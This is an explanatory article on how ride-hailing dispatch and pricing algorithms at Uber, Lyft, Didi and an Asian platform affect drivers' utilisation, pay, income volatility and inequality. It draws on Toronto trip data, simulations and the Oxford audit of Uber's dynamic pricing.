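# Driver Earnings in Algorithmic Dispatch: Income Stability and Pay for Serving Underserved Areas

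## How ride-hailing platforms assign trips and how drivers earn

In ride-hailing, a passenger requests a car through a phone app and a nearby driver, usually in a private car, picks them up. Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi run some of the largest platforms. Their combined total for 2024 was more than 28 billion trips, including delivery orders, according to Hall (2026) in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*.

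A platform's software makes three kinds of decision that affect a driver's earnings. Dispatch, or matching, determines which driver is offered which trip. Pricing sets what the passenger pays and what the driver receives. In repositioning, the platform uses maps, bonuses and direct offers to encourage idle drivers to move to another part of the city. Drivers choose when to log on and can turn requests down, but they can accept only the trips the platform offers them.

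These decisions affect how much drivers earn, how steady their income is and how evenly earnings are spread across drivers. They also affect service in different parts of the city. If a trip to the edge of the city means a long unpaid drive back, drivers have a reason to avoid going there, and residents wait longer for a car.

Uber's app originally sent each request to the nearest available driver. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) explain in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* that Uber has since moved to matching that aims to make the whole network efficient, though distance still counts for a lot. (This Hall, who worked at Uber, is not the economist cited above.) Matching is now part of a fast cycle, which Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026) model in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*. The platform observes requests and available drivers and posts a map of bonuses.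 Drivers move or stay put, and the software then pairs them with passengers. In practice, the cycle can restart every two minutes.

### One hour at the wheel

A driver who logs in on a weekday afternoon waits until a request arrives. She accepts it, drives to the pickup point, waits a minute or two for the passenger, and drives to the destination. After the drop-off she waits for another request, and she may be parked close to the next one or driving back empty from a suburb with no demand.

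Researchers and regulators number these stretches. Period 1 is the wait for a request. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024) also counts the empty drive back from an outlying area as Period 1. Period 2 is the drive to the pickup, and Period 3 is the time with the passenger in the car. Some studies label the minutes at the kerb Period 2.5. Engaged time runs from acceptance to drop-off, so it excludes only Period 1.

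Some of the best measurements come from Toronto, where a bylaw requires ride-hailing companies to hand over records of every trip. *Analysis of Driver Earnings in Toronto's Vehicle-for-Hire Industry* (Young, Farber and Rahman, 2024) used 84 million of those records. In the first four months of 2024, drivers spent an average of about 21 minutes of each hour in the app waiting for a request, 5 minutes driving to the passenger, 2 minutes at the kerb and 32 or 33 minutes with a passenger aboard.

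Most platforms pay by the trip and pay nothing for the wait between trips. The trip payment generally covers the time with a passenger in the car (Period 3), with a lower rate for time at the kerb. California's pay floor also counts the drive to the pickup, and a few places, including New York City, have minimum-pay formulas that raise the rate per trip to allow for waiting. Elsewhere, a driver's income depends on how much of each hour is paid. In *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?*, Young, Allen and Wang (2026) use Toronto's public data to calculate that drivers there had about 38 paid minutes per hour in the app in 2022 and about 31 in 2025.

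Jacobs and colleagues argue that the companies have an incentive to keep more drivers logged in than they need, because drivers' waiting time costs the platform little. A British driver in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, likewise complained that "it doesn't cost Uber anything" to have everyone on the road at once. Platforms do need some idle drivers, though. If almost all drivers were always busy, the nearest free car would usually be far away and passengers would wait a very long time.

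### The earnings identity

A driver's hourly income follows from a short piece of accounting:

net hourly earnings = utilisation × pay per hour with a passenger + bonuses − vehicle costs

Utilisation is the share of online time that a driver spends carrying passengers. Pay per passenger hour is what remains of the fare after the platform deducts its share, the take rate. Bonuses and vehicle costs are measured per hour online. Hall and colleagues use a shorter formula for driver earnings, (p − c)x, where p is the price of an hour of transportation, c is the extra cost of driving with a passenger compared with idling, and x is utilisation. The longer formula includes all vehicle costs because drivers also use fuel when they have no passenger.

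A driver who makes $50 per passenger hour, with no bonuses, grosses $30 an hour when busy 60% of the time and $22.50 when busy 45% of the time. Hall and colleagues calculate net earnings by subtracting 30 cents for each mile driven. In July 2017, Uber drivers travelled about 5.4 miles an hour (30%) slower without passengers than with them, which implies speeds of about 12.6 miles an hour without passengers and 18 with them.

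| | Busier driver | Less busy driver |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60% | 45% |
| Gross pay per hour online | $30.00 | $22.50 |
| Miles driven per hour online | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| Vehicle costs per hour online | $4.75 | $4.51 |
| Net earnings per hour online | $25.25 | $17.99 |

The less busy driver saves only 24 cents on the car while losing $7.50 in pay, so a 25% gap before costs becomes 29% after them. A higher cost per mile would widen it further, and thirty cents a mile may well be too low. Young, Farber and Rahman used cost estimates by vehicle make, model and year that included a share of insurance, financing and fees. Their median was 56 Canadian cents a kilometre, roughly twice as much after converting to US dollars and miles. By their estimate, the median Toronto driver grossed C$22.46 per hour in the app in early 2024 and kept C$5.97 after costs.

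A change in one term of the identity can also change the others. Hall and colleagues followed 36 US cities from June 2014 to January 2017, while Uber changed its base fares many times in each. Drivers' hourly earnings rose immediately after a fare increase, but the gain had largely gone within about eight weeks. A 10% higher base fare lowered utilisation by about 7% and the average surge multiplier (the factor by which fares rise when requests outnumber drivers) by about 2%, leaving hourly earnings 0.7% higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better pay had led drivers to work longer while higher fares put off some passengers, so each driver was occupied for less of the hour. Hall's review cites an estimate that the median Uber driver works about 1.9% more hours when hourly pay rises by 1%, several times the usual response in other work.

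Lyft guarantees that drivers receive at least 70% of what their passengers pay each week, after taxes and other outside fees. It introduced the guarantee in selected markets in February 2024 and extended it nationwide three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) studied the rollout in the Los Angeles area in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*. The guarantee sets a minimum for the driver's share of fares but not for the number of fares, so it pays nothing for time spent waiting without a trip.

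### Which hours count

Studies measure utilisation and hourly pay in different ways, and the choice of measure can hide time a driver would notice, such as the wait for a request. Li and colleagues could see when a driver accepted a trip but not when she became available, so their utilisation figure is passenger time divided by engaged time, which excludes that wait.

In Toronto, passenger time fell from 61.4% of all time in the app in 2023 to 54.4% in early 2024. As a share of engaged time, it rose slightly, from about 82.7% to 83.1%. Nearly all of the decline came from extra waiting, which engaged time excludes. Median gross earnings per engaged hour likewise barely moved, from C$33.52 to C$33.18, while earnings per hour in the app dropped from C$25.23 to C$22.46.

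An hourly earnings figure means little unless the reader knows which hours it includes. The consultancy BRG (2025) used engaged hours throughout its analysis of app-based work in California. In Britain, an employment tribunal and Uber have defined working time differently, and *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* plots hourly pay under both definitions.

Counting every logged-in minute as work may overstate drivers' hours because, as Hall and colleagues point out, drivers leave the app on while they run errands or drive towards the busy part of town. Many also wait on two apps at once. About 60% of Toronto drivers used both Uber and Lyft in the period that Young, Farber and Rahman studied, so the city's analysts removed overlaps between the two companies' logs before their calculations to avoid counting the same wait twice. This doesn't separate errands from waiting, but leaving out all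 waiting seems the larger error when estimating what an evening's driving is worth.

Empty miles, those driven without a passenger, are distinct from empty time. They cost drivers money, and drivers often earn nothing for them. In Toronto they made up about a third of all ride-hailing distance in 2025, roughly 1.08 million kilometres a day. In early 2024 drivers spent 42% of their app time waiting or heading to a pickup but covered only 34% of their distance that way. Drivers can save fuel by parking between requests, but after a distant drop-off a driver can do this only if she is willing to wait there.

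### Undersupplied, low-demand and underserved areas

An area is undersupplied when it has more trip requests than available drivers. When a concert ends, 300 people may request a car within ten minutes while 40 drivers are free nearby, though this kind of shortage is usually brief.

A low-demand area has few requests, whatever the number of drivers. A residential suburb might produce three requests an hour on a weekday afternoon. If four drivers are parked there, passengers get a car quickly, but each driver waits an average of well over an hour between trips.

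An underserved area is one whose residents wait longer or get fewer rides than people elsewhere. For example, a car might typically take fifteen minutes to arrive in an outlying district with limited bus service, but four minutes downtown. At any given moment, an underserved area may also be undersupplied, low-demand or neither.

Surge, a temporary increase in fares or driver pay, responds to undersupply. So do zone bonuses, which reward drivers for going to a marked area and completing a trip from there. Public concern is mostly about underserved areas, which can lack good service without being undersupplied. Late in the evening, for example, an outlying district may have one request and one free driver fifteen minutes away. Supply matches demand, so there is little undersupply to trigger surge, but the passenger still waits. If residents have learned that cars take too long, some will have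 stopped opening the app, and demand there will look lower than it is.

A platform may not offer a bonus even where drivers are visibly in short supply. Xu and colleagues find that a platform seeking profit should pay a bonus only where the extra drivers lead to trips valuable enough to cover its full cost, including the money that goes to drivers who would have served the area anyway. Raising fares instead can burden people who have few other ways to travel. Studies of ride-hailing taxes in Hall's review found that demand responds least to price in neighbourhoods with poor transit and low car ownership, so riders there end up paying the increase.

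### How a driver ends up somewhere quiet

There are four main routes, and they differ in what the driver gets paid for.

- A trip ends there. The driver earns the fare for the way out and usually nothing for the way back. At $50 per passenger hour, a 30-minute trip pays $25. If the driver then returns empty for 25 minutes, she has made about $27 an hour before costs, less than the busier driver in the table. Li and colleagues note that the supply of drivers in any place depends partly on where earlier passengers wanted to go, so this happens constantly and without anyone planning it.
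- The platform offers a distant pickup there. Fifteen unpaid minutes to reach a passenger who wants a ten-minute ride turns $8.33 of pay into $20 an hour.
- A zone bonus draws her. The money is extra, but in the scheme that Xu and colleagues model, only drivers who then get a match receive it. Someone who makes the drive and gets no request has spent the time and fuel for nothing.
- She accepts a relocation offer, a stated payment for driving to another area without a passenger. The drive itself earns money, whether or not a trip follows.

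Platforms also show heat maps and suggestions that carry no payment, and a driver who acts on one bears all the risk. Drivers can ignore bonuses and relocation offers, but a bad drop-off or a long pickup comes with the trip request, and how easily a driver can avoid it depends on what the app shows before she accepts. Some platforms now show the destination and the pay in advance.

### Volatility and inequality

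Income volatility is how much one driver's earnings vary over time. Income inequality is how much earnings differ between drivers over the same period. Suppose Ana makes $800 in each of four weeks, while Ben makes $1,300, $300, $1,200 and $400. Both finish the month with $3,200, so there is no inequality between them, but Ben may have trouble with the rent in week two. Carl, who makes $400 every week, has an income as steady as Ana's but half as large.

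The usual measure of volatility is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) divided by the average. Ana's is zero. Ben's weekly earnings typically lie about $453 from his $800 average, so his is 0.57. Dividing by the average allows a fair comparison between high and low earners. The measure doesn't distinguish swings a driver can foresee, such as a good Friday night every week, from those she can't.

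The common measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone earns the same, to 1, when one person earns everything. One way to calculate it is to take the average gap in earnings between two drivers drawn at random, allowing the same driver to be drawn twice, and divide it by twice the average earnings. For Ana and Carl, it is 0.17.

Measured earnings inequality depends on the length of the period. Ana and Ben's earnings have a Gini coefficient of zero over the month, but 0.12 in the first week and 0.23 in the second. Over a short period, one driver's luck looks like a lasting difference between drivers, so a dispatch rule can appear unfair over a day but fair over a month.

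Monthly earnings also depend on hours worked. The average Toronto driver completed 83 trips a month in 2023 and the median driver only 45, so monthly totals vary widely for reasons that have little to do with dispatch. Hourly earnings are a better basis for comparison. In early 2024, the middle half of drivers grossed between C$19.97 and C$24.88 per hour in the app. After vehicle costs, the range was C$1.84 to C$9.56, and 17% of drivers lost money. The gross range is probably too narrow, because Young, Farber and Rahman had no direct record of surge pay or tips and used averages for both, which hides some of the differences between drivers.

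## How the choice of driver for each trip spreads income unevenly

A driver's utilisation depends on how soon she gets her next trip, which the platform decides through dispatch. A dispatch rule can raise average utilisation and still leave one driver parked for forty minutes while another, with the same car and shift, goes straight from trip to trip.

### From request to match

Didi used to broadcast each request to every free driver within a set radius and give it to whoever accepted first. It then moved to central assignment, a change that Qin, Tang and colleagues, in *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning*, describe from inside the company. The software now works in short cycles:

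1. For a few seconds, the platform collects all open requests and all free drivers into a batch.
2. It discards pairs that make no sense, such as a driver who is too far away.
3. It gives every remaining pair of driver and request a score.
4. It chooses the set of pairs with the highest total score, allowing each driver one request at most and each request one driver.

Anyone left unmatched waits for the next batch. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, an account of matching at Lyft, show why the short wait is worthwhile. In their example, driver B is two minutes from the first passenger and driver A is three minutes away. A minute later, a second passenger appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If the nearest driver, B, has already been sent to the first passenger, A must pick up the second, and the two pickups take 12 minutes of driving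 in total. Matching both passengers together sends A to the first and B to the second, which takes 8 minutes.

The simplest score is the negative of the pickup distance. Didi considered scoring by fare but decided against it because, whenever requests outnumbered drivers, the software would serve the most expensive trips first, repeatedly pass over short ones, and send drivers on longer pickups.

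Central assignment probably helps drivers on average. *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms*, a study of a ride-hailing market that moved from letting drivers choose trips to assigning them, links the change to higher utilisation and earnings. Income can still be spread very unevenly, however, and the spread depends heavily on the score.

### Identical drivers, unequal weeks

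*Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality* (Bokányi and Hannák, 2019, revised 2020) isolates the effect of nearest-driver matching in an early simulation where drivers differ only in location. The simulated city is a square grid with 100-metre blocks. Every car travels at the same speed for a 40-hour week and waits wherever its last passenger got out. Each request goes to the nearest free car within a kilometre, and passengers give up after five minutes without a match. Drivers earn $2 a trip plus $1 a kilometre, roughly what UberX charged in Boston, minus fuel costs.

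The model leaves out surge pricing, future value and drivers' own choices, so it is a poor guide to what Uber or Lyft drivers earn today. But it does show how much inequality the rule can create among drivers who work equally hard.

Demand in the model is the distance passengers want to travel divided by the distance the cars could drive in the same time. In New York's 2013 taxi records, this hourly ratio ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75. The table gives the Gini coefficient at the low end of demand. Its last column converts each coefficient into the average gap between two drivers' weekly pay, assuming the average driver makes $800 a week.

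| Cars per square kilometre | Gini coefficient at low demand | Average gap between two drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | $288 |
| 15 | 0.32 | $512 |
| 25 | 0.45 | $720 |

National income distributions, which cover people in very different jobs, typically have Gini coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. At a demand ratio of 0.6, the coefficient among drivers fell to about 0.01 at all three densities, which would be a gap of $16. When cars are busy most of the time, drivers have little idle time, so bad luck has less effect on their income.

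Income becomes more unequal as the fleet grows, even when demand grows in step with it. Increasing the fleet from 3 to 30 cars per square kilometre at a demand ratio of 0.2 raised average income by only 3% but nearly doubled the Gini coefficient. Presumably a dense fleet always has a car right beside the passenger, so requests in the centre seldom reach drivers a few blocks further out. Adding drivers without adding passengers is worse because it lowers the demand ratio. Average income then falls almost in proportion, from about $9,400 to $4,700 in the model's notional dollars when the ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and the spread around it widens.

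### Stranded at the edge

In the basic version of the model city, pickups and drop-offs follow the same spatial pattern, so drivers finish trips roughly where the next requests will appear. On a weekday evening in a real city, trips flow outward from the centre instead. Bokányi and Hannák modelled this by clustering pickups tightly in the centre and scattering drop-offs more widely around it.

Inequality then persisted even with plenty of passengers. At a demand ratio of 0.6, the Gini coefficient was still 0.38, compared with 0.01 in the balanced city. At a ratio of 0.48, average income was about half that of the balanced city.

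A driver takes a passenger to the edge of the city and waits there. The next requests come from the centre, and the software gives them to cars in the centre because they are nearer. The drivers who get those trips also end up at the edge, one by one, until much of the fleet is waiting where almost nobody wants a ride.

Driving back empty helps. At 15 cars per square kilometre and a demand ratio of 0.4, having every idle driver cruise towards the centre cut the outward-flow city's Gini coefficient from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised average income by almost 200%, even after paying for the extra fuel. (The 0.22 is hard to square with the 0.38 at higher demand, since the paper describes inequality in this city as falling slowly while demand rises. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its exact size.)

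In the balanced cities, by contrast, cruising left average income unchanged and made incomes more unequal, perhaps because waiting cars were already spread out to match the requests and cruising bunched them together. Unlike the platform, a driver can't easily tell whether a city is balanced at a given hour.

Bokányi and Hannák also tested a rule that gives each trip to the lowest earner so far among the free drivers within a kilometre of the passenger. It narrowed the spread of incomes in every layout they tried, and in the balanced cities it did better than picking a nearby driver at random. In the outward-flow city it also raised average income, because the lowest earner near a central passenger tended to be someone stranded towards the outskirts, and the trip got that driver working again.

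The rule seems to have almost no drawbacks partly because of the kilometre limit. A car in the model covers that distance in a couple of minutes, so passing over the nearest driver adds little delay. At the large Asian platform described below, the average pickup took drivers about five and a half minutes, and a lowest-earner rule with a wider radius would add unpaid driving and passenger waiting. Later dispatch rules with an explicit fairness goal try to manage this added time.

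### Scoring a trip by where it ends

Platforms have also addressed the stranding problem by including in the score what a driver is likely to earn after the trip. Lyft estimates how much an average driver at a given place and time will make over the following hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am, one of whom goes on to make $300 and the other $150. The value of being there at that time is the average, $225.

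The score for giving a trip to a driver is then

score = r + (1 − p) × (γ^d × V(destination) − V(current location))

where r is the expected payment for the trip, p is the chance of a cancellation, V is the value of being in a place at that time, and γ^d discounts later earnings according to the trip's duration, d. The score measures how much better off the trip leaves the driver than her present position would suggest.

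Lyft estimates V by reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its estimates using the results of its own decisions. The software raises the value of a place when a trip from there leaves a driver better off than expected, and lowers it every few seconds while drivers sit idle there. Didi's early system learned from about a month of past trips and updated far less often.

Subtracting V(current location) favors drivers in quiet areas. Suppose a request pays $15 and ends where V is $30. Two drivers could take it, one downtown, where V is $40, and one in a quiet district, where V is $25. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the downtown driver scores 15 + 30 − 40 = 5 and the other scores 15 + 30 − 25 = 20. The trip goes to the driver in the quiet district, who has worse prospects, unless a much longer pickup cancels out her advantage.

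Qin and colleagues point out that this works only when drivers outnumber requests. If there are two requests and both drivers get one, the platform subtracts $40 and $25 whichever way it pairs them, so the subtraction doesn't affect the choice. It also doesn't help much deep inside a low-demand area, where every driver close enough to a request has the same poor prospects. It mostly benefits drivers on the border of a busier district.

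The destination term lowers the scores of trips to quiet areas. If a downtown driver could take either of two $15 trips, one ending in a place worth $40 and the other in a suburb worth $30, the first scores 15 and the second 5. If only one driver is free, the passenger going to the suburb waits. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, an engineering post about a similar system, says that the company nudges matches towards higher-value places and counts idle time as zero reward so that "dead-end locations" score badly. This strands fewer drivers but also sends fewer cars to places that may already be underserved.

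Which places are quiet depends on the hour. Didi estimated high values for the suburbs just before the morning rush, when commuters are about to travel in, and for the centre before the evening rush. Lyft's map of San Francisco showed good prospects only downtown at night, but across much of the Bay Area on a weekday morning. A trip to the suburbs may therefore help a driver's earnings at 6 am but hurt them at 11 pm.

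Evidence from outside the companies indicates that these differences are real. *Evaluation of Ride-Sourcing Search Frictions and Driver Productivity* (2018) used records from RideAustin, a service in Austin, Texas, and found that drivers' later earnings varied with where a trip had taken them. The records include only completed trips, so they don't show unmet demand.

Lyft tested its system in 2021 by switching it on and off for hours at a time across its markets, because drivers split into two groups within a city would have competed for the same passengers. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the company estimated more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Uber measured a 0.52% rise in driver earnings and has since used its system in over 400 cities. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reported a 1.3% gain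 in total driver income at Didi.

The three companies' accounts report all of these gains as totals or averages, with no breakdown by driver or district, so they can't show whether a driver who spends her evenings at the edge of town shares in them. V also describes a typical driver, so it gives the same score to two drivers parked side by side even if one has had three bad days and the other three good ones.

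### Priority for drivers who work the hours the platform wants

Some platforms favour drivers who work more when assigning trips. Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a leading ride-hailing company in Asia, which they call Platform X. They obtained records of every completed trip in December 2018 from the transport bureau of a city of about 11 million people, and analysed the 21 weekdays, which covered 40,104 drivers and nearly 4.2 million driver-hours. The company had more than 90% of the market, and few drivers used a second app.

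Platform X normally offers a request to drivers within three kilometres, giving priority to those with higher scores. A driver's score is the total points she earned over the previous thirty days for time spent carrying passengers, with extra points at certain hours. The app shows each driver her score, her rank in the city and the formula, with a note that a higher score means higher priority.

A driver's pay at 7 am depends on what she did at other times, even though every driver has the same fare schedule and keeps 79.1% of the fare. The researchers split drivers into two groups and classed about 59% as "high-performing", meaning that they had worked at least two consecutive hours at midday or at night on eight or more of the weekdays. This classification did not measure how well they drove.

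High-performing drivers earned 8.2% more per hour than other drivers working in the same districts at the same hours. The difference was 3.8 on average hourly pay of about 50, in a currency the paper does not name. High performers received 7.1% more orders an hour and spent 10.5% less time waiting for them. When drivers worked mattered far more than how many hours they worked. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of monthly hours (27 to 172) was associated with 0.9% higher hourly pay, while the same move in the share of hours worked at midday or night (55% to 72%) was associated with 6.4%.

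Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap, such as better drivers choosing better schedules. The two groups worked in much the same districts. High-performing drivers cancelled less often, and they drove only 0.5% faster, which would explain about 0.24 of the 3.8-unit gap. Comparing drivers within the same square kilometre and quarter of an hour barely changed the gap, but this test covered only drivers who had also been active in the previous hour. Among them, the gap was already smaller before the adjustment, at 2.7 units or roughly 6%. Some of the full 8.2% gap may therefore reflect the slow first hour of a shift, which occasional drivers go through more often. Six per cent is probably the safer estimate of the effect of priority.

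The platform gains from this arrangement because it has too many drivers at some hours and too few at others. The researchers estimate that the average driver's outside option was worth about 25 an hour in the morning and 68 late at night. Promising night drivers first pick of trips when other drivers are plentiful costs the company much less than paying everyone enough to work at night.

They then used an estimated model of the market to predict what would happen if orders went to nearby drivers at random. Driver surplus is what drivers gain from driving beyond their outside option.

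| Change without priority | Fares stay the same | Platform resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Platform revenue | −12.16% | −1.42% |
| Surplus of all drivers | +0.14% | +0.49% |
| Drivers who keep the favoured schedule | −0.63% | −0.16% |
| Drivers already on flexible schedules | +0.69% | +0.99% |
| Drivers who switch to flexible schedules | +3.51% | +3.81% |

If fares stay the same, too few drivers work at midday and in the late afternoon. If the platform can adjust fares, it raises them by an average of 7.79%, and passengers pay for much of the drivers' gain. About one driver in ten gives up the favoured schedule. Drivers from outside the city, who tend to work long hours anyway, are more likely to lose. The overall gain to drivers is small, so the priority rule mainly shifts income from drivers who want to choose their hours to those willing to work the hours the platform favours.

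Buchholz (2024), in a discussion also titled *Driving the Drivers*, observes that in this model, giving a driver more trips is mathematically the same as paying her more per trip. He suggests that a company might still prefer to use dispatch because the difference in pay is then harder to see. Platform X's drivers could see their scores, but the app's explanation did not include how much money an extra ten points was worth.

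Priority can also depend on service records. *More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025), a preliminary study of a Chinese cargo platform, examined two weeks of orders in which several drivers could apply for a job and the platform picked one. Drivers with better ratings, longer tenure and more completed orders tended to win, and high-scoring drivers earned roughly 15% more in the same hour. Customers canceled less often on these drivers, which gives this preference a justification that Platform X's lacks. However, newcomers can build up tenure and completed orders only by getting work.

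### Whether luck evens out

A driver who is unlucky one day in the simulation may be lucky on another. Bokányi and Hannák concede that the income differences in their model would disappear in the long run, although this could take a considerable time.

Pay differences caused by ordinary luck even out fairly fast. In Platform X's records, hourly pay averaged 50, with a standard deviation of 24.5. If each hour's pay were an independent draw, a driver's average over a 40-hour week would typically be within about 8% of 50, and the Gini coefficient among identical drivers would be only about 0.04. Over four such weeks, the typical deviation would halve.

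The simulated drivers did so much worse because their luck carried over from one hour to the next. A car stranded on the outskirts at three o'clock was still there at four. Real drivers can leave by driving some miles without a passenger, so actual inequality from this source should fall between the two figures. It will be nearer the higher figure for drivers who live or regularly work on the outskirts, since they start from the same poor position every day.

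Differences created by a priority rule do not average out over time. A high-performing driver at Platform X worked about 159 hours over the month, so an extra 3.8 an hour came to about 600. Independent luck would typically shift earnings by about 310 over the same hours. In any single hour, luck matters far more than the rule, and a driver comparing earnings with a friend would struggle to detect the rule's effect.

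Bokányi and Hannák also argue that early differences can grow through ratings and similar mechanisms outside their model. Platform X's score may be an example, because a driver who receives fewer orders collects fewer points and then has lower priority. This effect looks weak for full-time drivers, however. An order added about 0.3 points on average, and the sample score shown in the paper is 236.6, so missing ten orders would lower it by about 1%. The same loss would lower a newcomer's score of 20 by about 15%.

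Bad luck can hurt drivers even if it evens out over three months, because rent, car payments and insurance are due every week or month. Vehicle costs also make take-home pay swing more than gross pay. At Toronto's median earnings for early 2024, an 8% drop in gross pay with costs unchanged would cut take-home pay by about 30%. Bokányi and Hannák warn that a driver trying to reach a weekly target after a bad start may work unsafe amounts of overtime.

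Drivers appear to value protection against a bad week. Li and colleagues estimated that Lyft's weekly 70% guarantee raised the hours drivers worked for the company by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. The response was strongest among drivers with lower earnings and more uncertain incomes, and 26% larger among full-time drivers than part-time ones. Lyft began showing drivers how each fare was split at the same time, which may explain part of the response.

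## How pay for each trip is set and why it varies

Two drivers who complete the same number of trips can still finish the week with different incomes, because the platform also sets what each trip pays. A driver used to be able to work this out with a calculator. Uber had a rate per mile and a rate per minute, multiplied the total by any surge, and took a fixed commission:

driver's pay = (base fare + miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) × surge × (1 − commission)

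In the UK the commission was 20% at first and later 25%, so a driver's pay rose with the passenger's fare. At 25%, the driver received £15 from a £20 fare, or £22.50 if surge pricing raised the fare to £30.

Uber phased out this formula. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, describes how this happened in Britain.

- From 2020, Uber brought in upfront pricing in the UK, the Netherlands and other European markets, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*. The software predicts a trip's length and duration and quotes one sum in advance. The change reached the United States in July 2022, as San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025.
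- In February 2022, the commission charge disappeared from British drivers' payment records. The UK Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that Uber's drivers were workers and not independent contractors, and Uber responded by having passengers pay the company directly.
- In February 2023, Uber started dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it covered the whole country. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's payment separately. Both depend on the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the chance that someone cancels, and other factors that Uber does not disclose.

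A £30 fare can now come with £22.50 for the driver, or £15, or occasionally more than £30.

A fixed quote also shifts the cost of a bad prediction to the driver. Under per-minute rates, a traffic jam or a detour added to the driver's earnings. Sharp's report for Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), *The human price of dynamic pay*, gives the example of Mehmet, a London driver who often takes airport passengers by the M25 motorway because it is faster than the shorter route in the app. He said Uber refuses to pay for the extra miles.

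### What the driver can see

The offer appears on the driver's phone with the destination, the payment and a countdown, which Mehmet says lasts six seconds. Uber presents this as a gain for drivers, and its spokesperson Zahid Arab told San Francisco Public Press that upfront pricing "lets them decide what's worth their time". The old rates support his point, because drivers knew the formula but learned what a trip paid only when it ended.

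A driver cannot see what the passenger is paying. Uber removed passenger fares from drivers' weekly reports and forbids drivers to ask. Around the end of 2024 it began showing British drivers the average share it had kept over the week, with no figures for individual trips. The share of fares that Lyft guarantees drivers is also calculated over the week. The driver also cannot see what other drivers would get for the same request, so she can compare an offer with her costs but not with the going rate.

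### The Oxford audit

The most detailed evidence on what changed comes from Uber's own files. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in Britain and the EU, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to request their data, and Binns's team analysed the replies. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. No file linked a passenger's fare to the driver's pay for the same trip, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp. They removed names and other direct identifiers before the analysis.

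The audit used replies received between October 2023 and December 2024. They covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, with at least 100,000 trips each year. A workshop with 15 drivers helped the researchers choose what to measure.

The table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. Pay is adjusted for inflation and excludes vehicle costs. The last row is the first row divided by the second, so it is approximate.

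| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per engaged hour | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Engaged share of logged-in time | 60% | 53% | −12% |

Drivers earned only slightly less per engaged hour after the change. Extra waiting accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in earnings, much as in Toronto. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

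Dynamic pricing may have lengthened drivers' waits by raising fares and putting off passengers. But drivers at the workshop also complained of a recent influx of new drivers, which one put at 10,000, and that would have lengthened waits under the old rates too. The researchers say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay or waiting.

Uber used to keep 25% of every fare. After the change, its mean share was still 25%, which supports its claim that its cut is stable, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Only 46% of drivers still received an average of 75% or more of the fare.

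Uber can take more of the total fares while its average share per trip stays the same, if it keeps a bigger share of expensive trips. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, for example, its average share is 25%, but it takes £17 of the £50 total, or 34%. The audit found this kind of pattern, with passengers paying more per minute and drivers earning less per minute where Uber's share was larger.

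The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. These amounts are before deducting Uber's other costs. The researchers don't mention adjusting them for inflation, which may explain part of the increase.

### Winners and losers

Among the 114 drivers with records for every month from February 2022 to February 2024, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers describe this drop as larger than the 14% in the table, but it is only 8%. They may not have adjusted these two hourly figures for inflation. Pay fell for 93 drivers and rose for 21. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Their pay then diverged, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024.

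The researchers concluded that inequality grew, but their evidence is weak. They sorted drivers by whether their pay had gone up or down, and groups sorted this way will always separate, even if chance caused every change. The gap narrowed after the sorting period ended, which suggests that some of it was temporary luck. The count of 93 against 21 is better evidence that the decline was widespread. Comparing the Gini coefficient of hourly pay before and after would be a better test of inequality.

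None of the factors the researchers examined clearly explains why some drivers' pay held up better than others'. The groups had similar hours and experience. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more offers, and more of their trips paid about 76% of the fare, but neither difference was large.

### Did pay become unpredictable?

Drivers at the workshop said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the Oxford researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, then used it to predict pay in another year. They measured its accuracy by R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number is worse.

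| Model trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 0.86 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

A model trained on 2022 trips was useless in 2023, but by 2024 a model trained on the previous year's trips did as well as models had done before the change. This looks like an abrupt break followed by a new pattern, which the researchers accept drivers may be able to learn over time. Sharp's claim that predictability "collapsed" therefore goes further than the audit supports.

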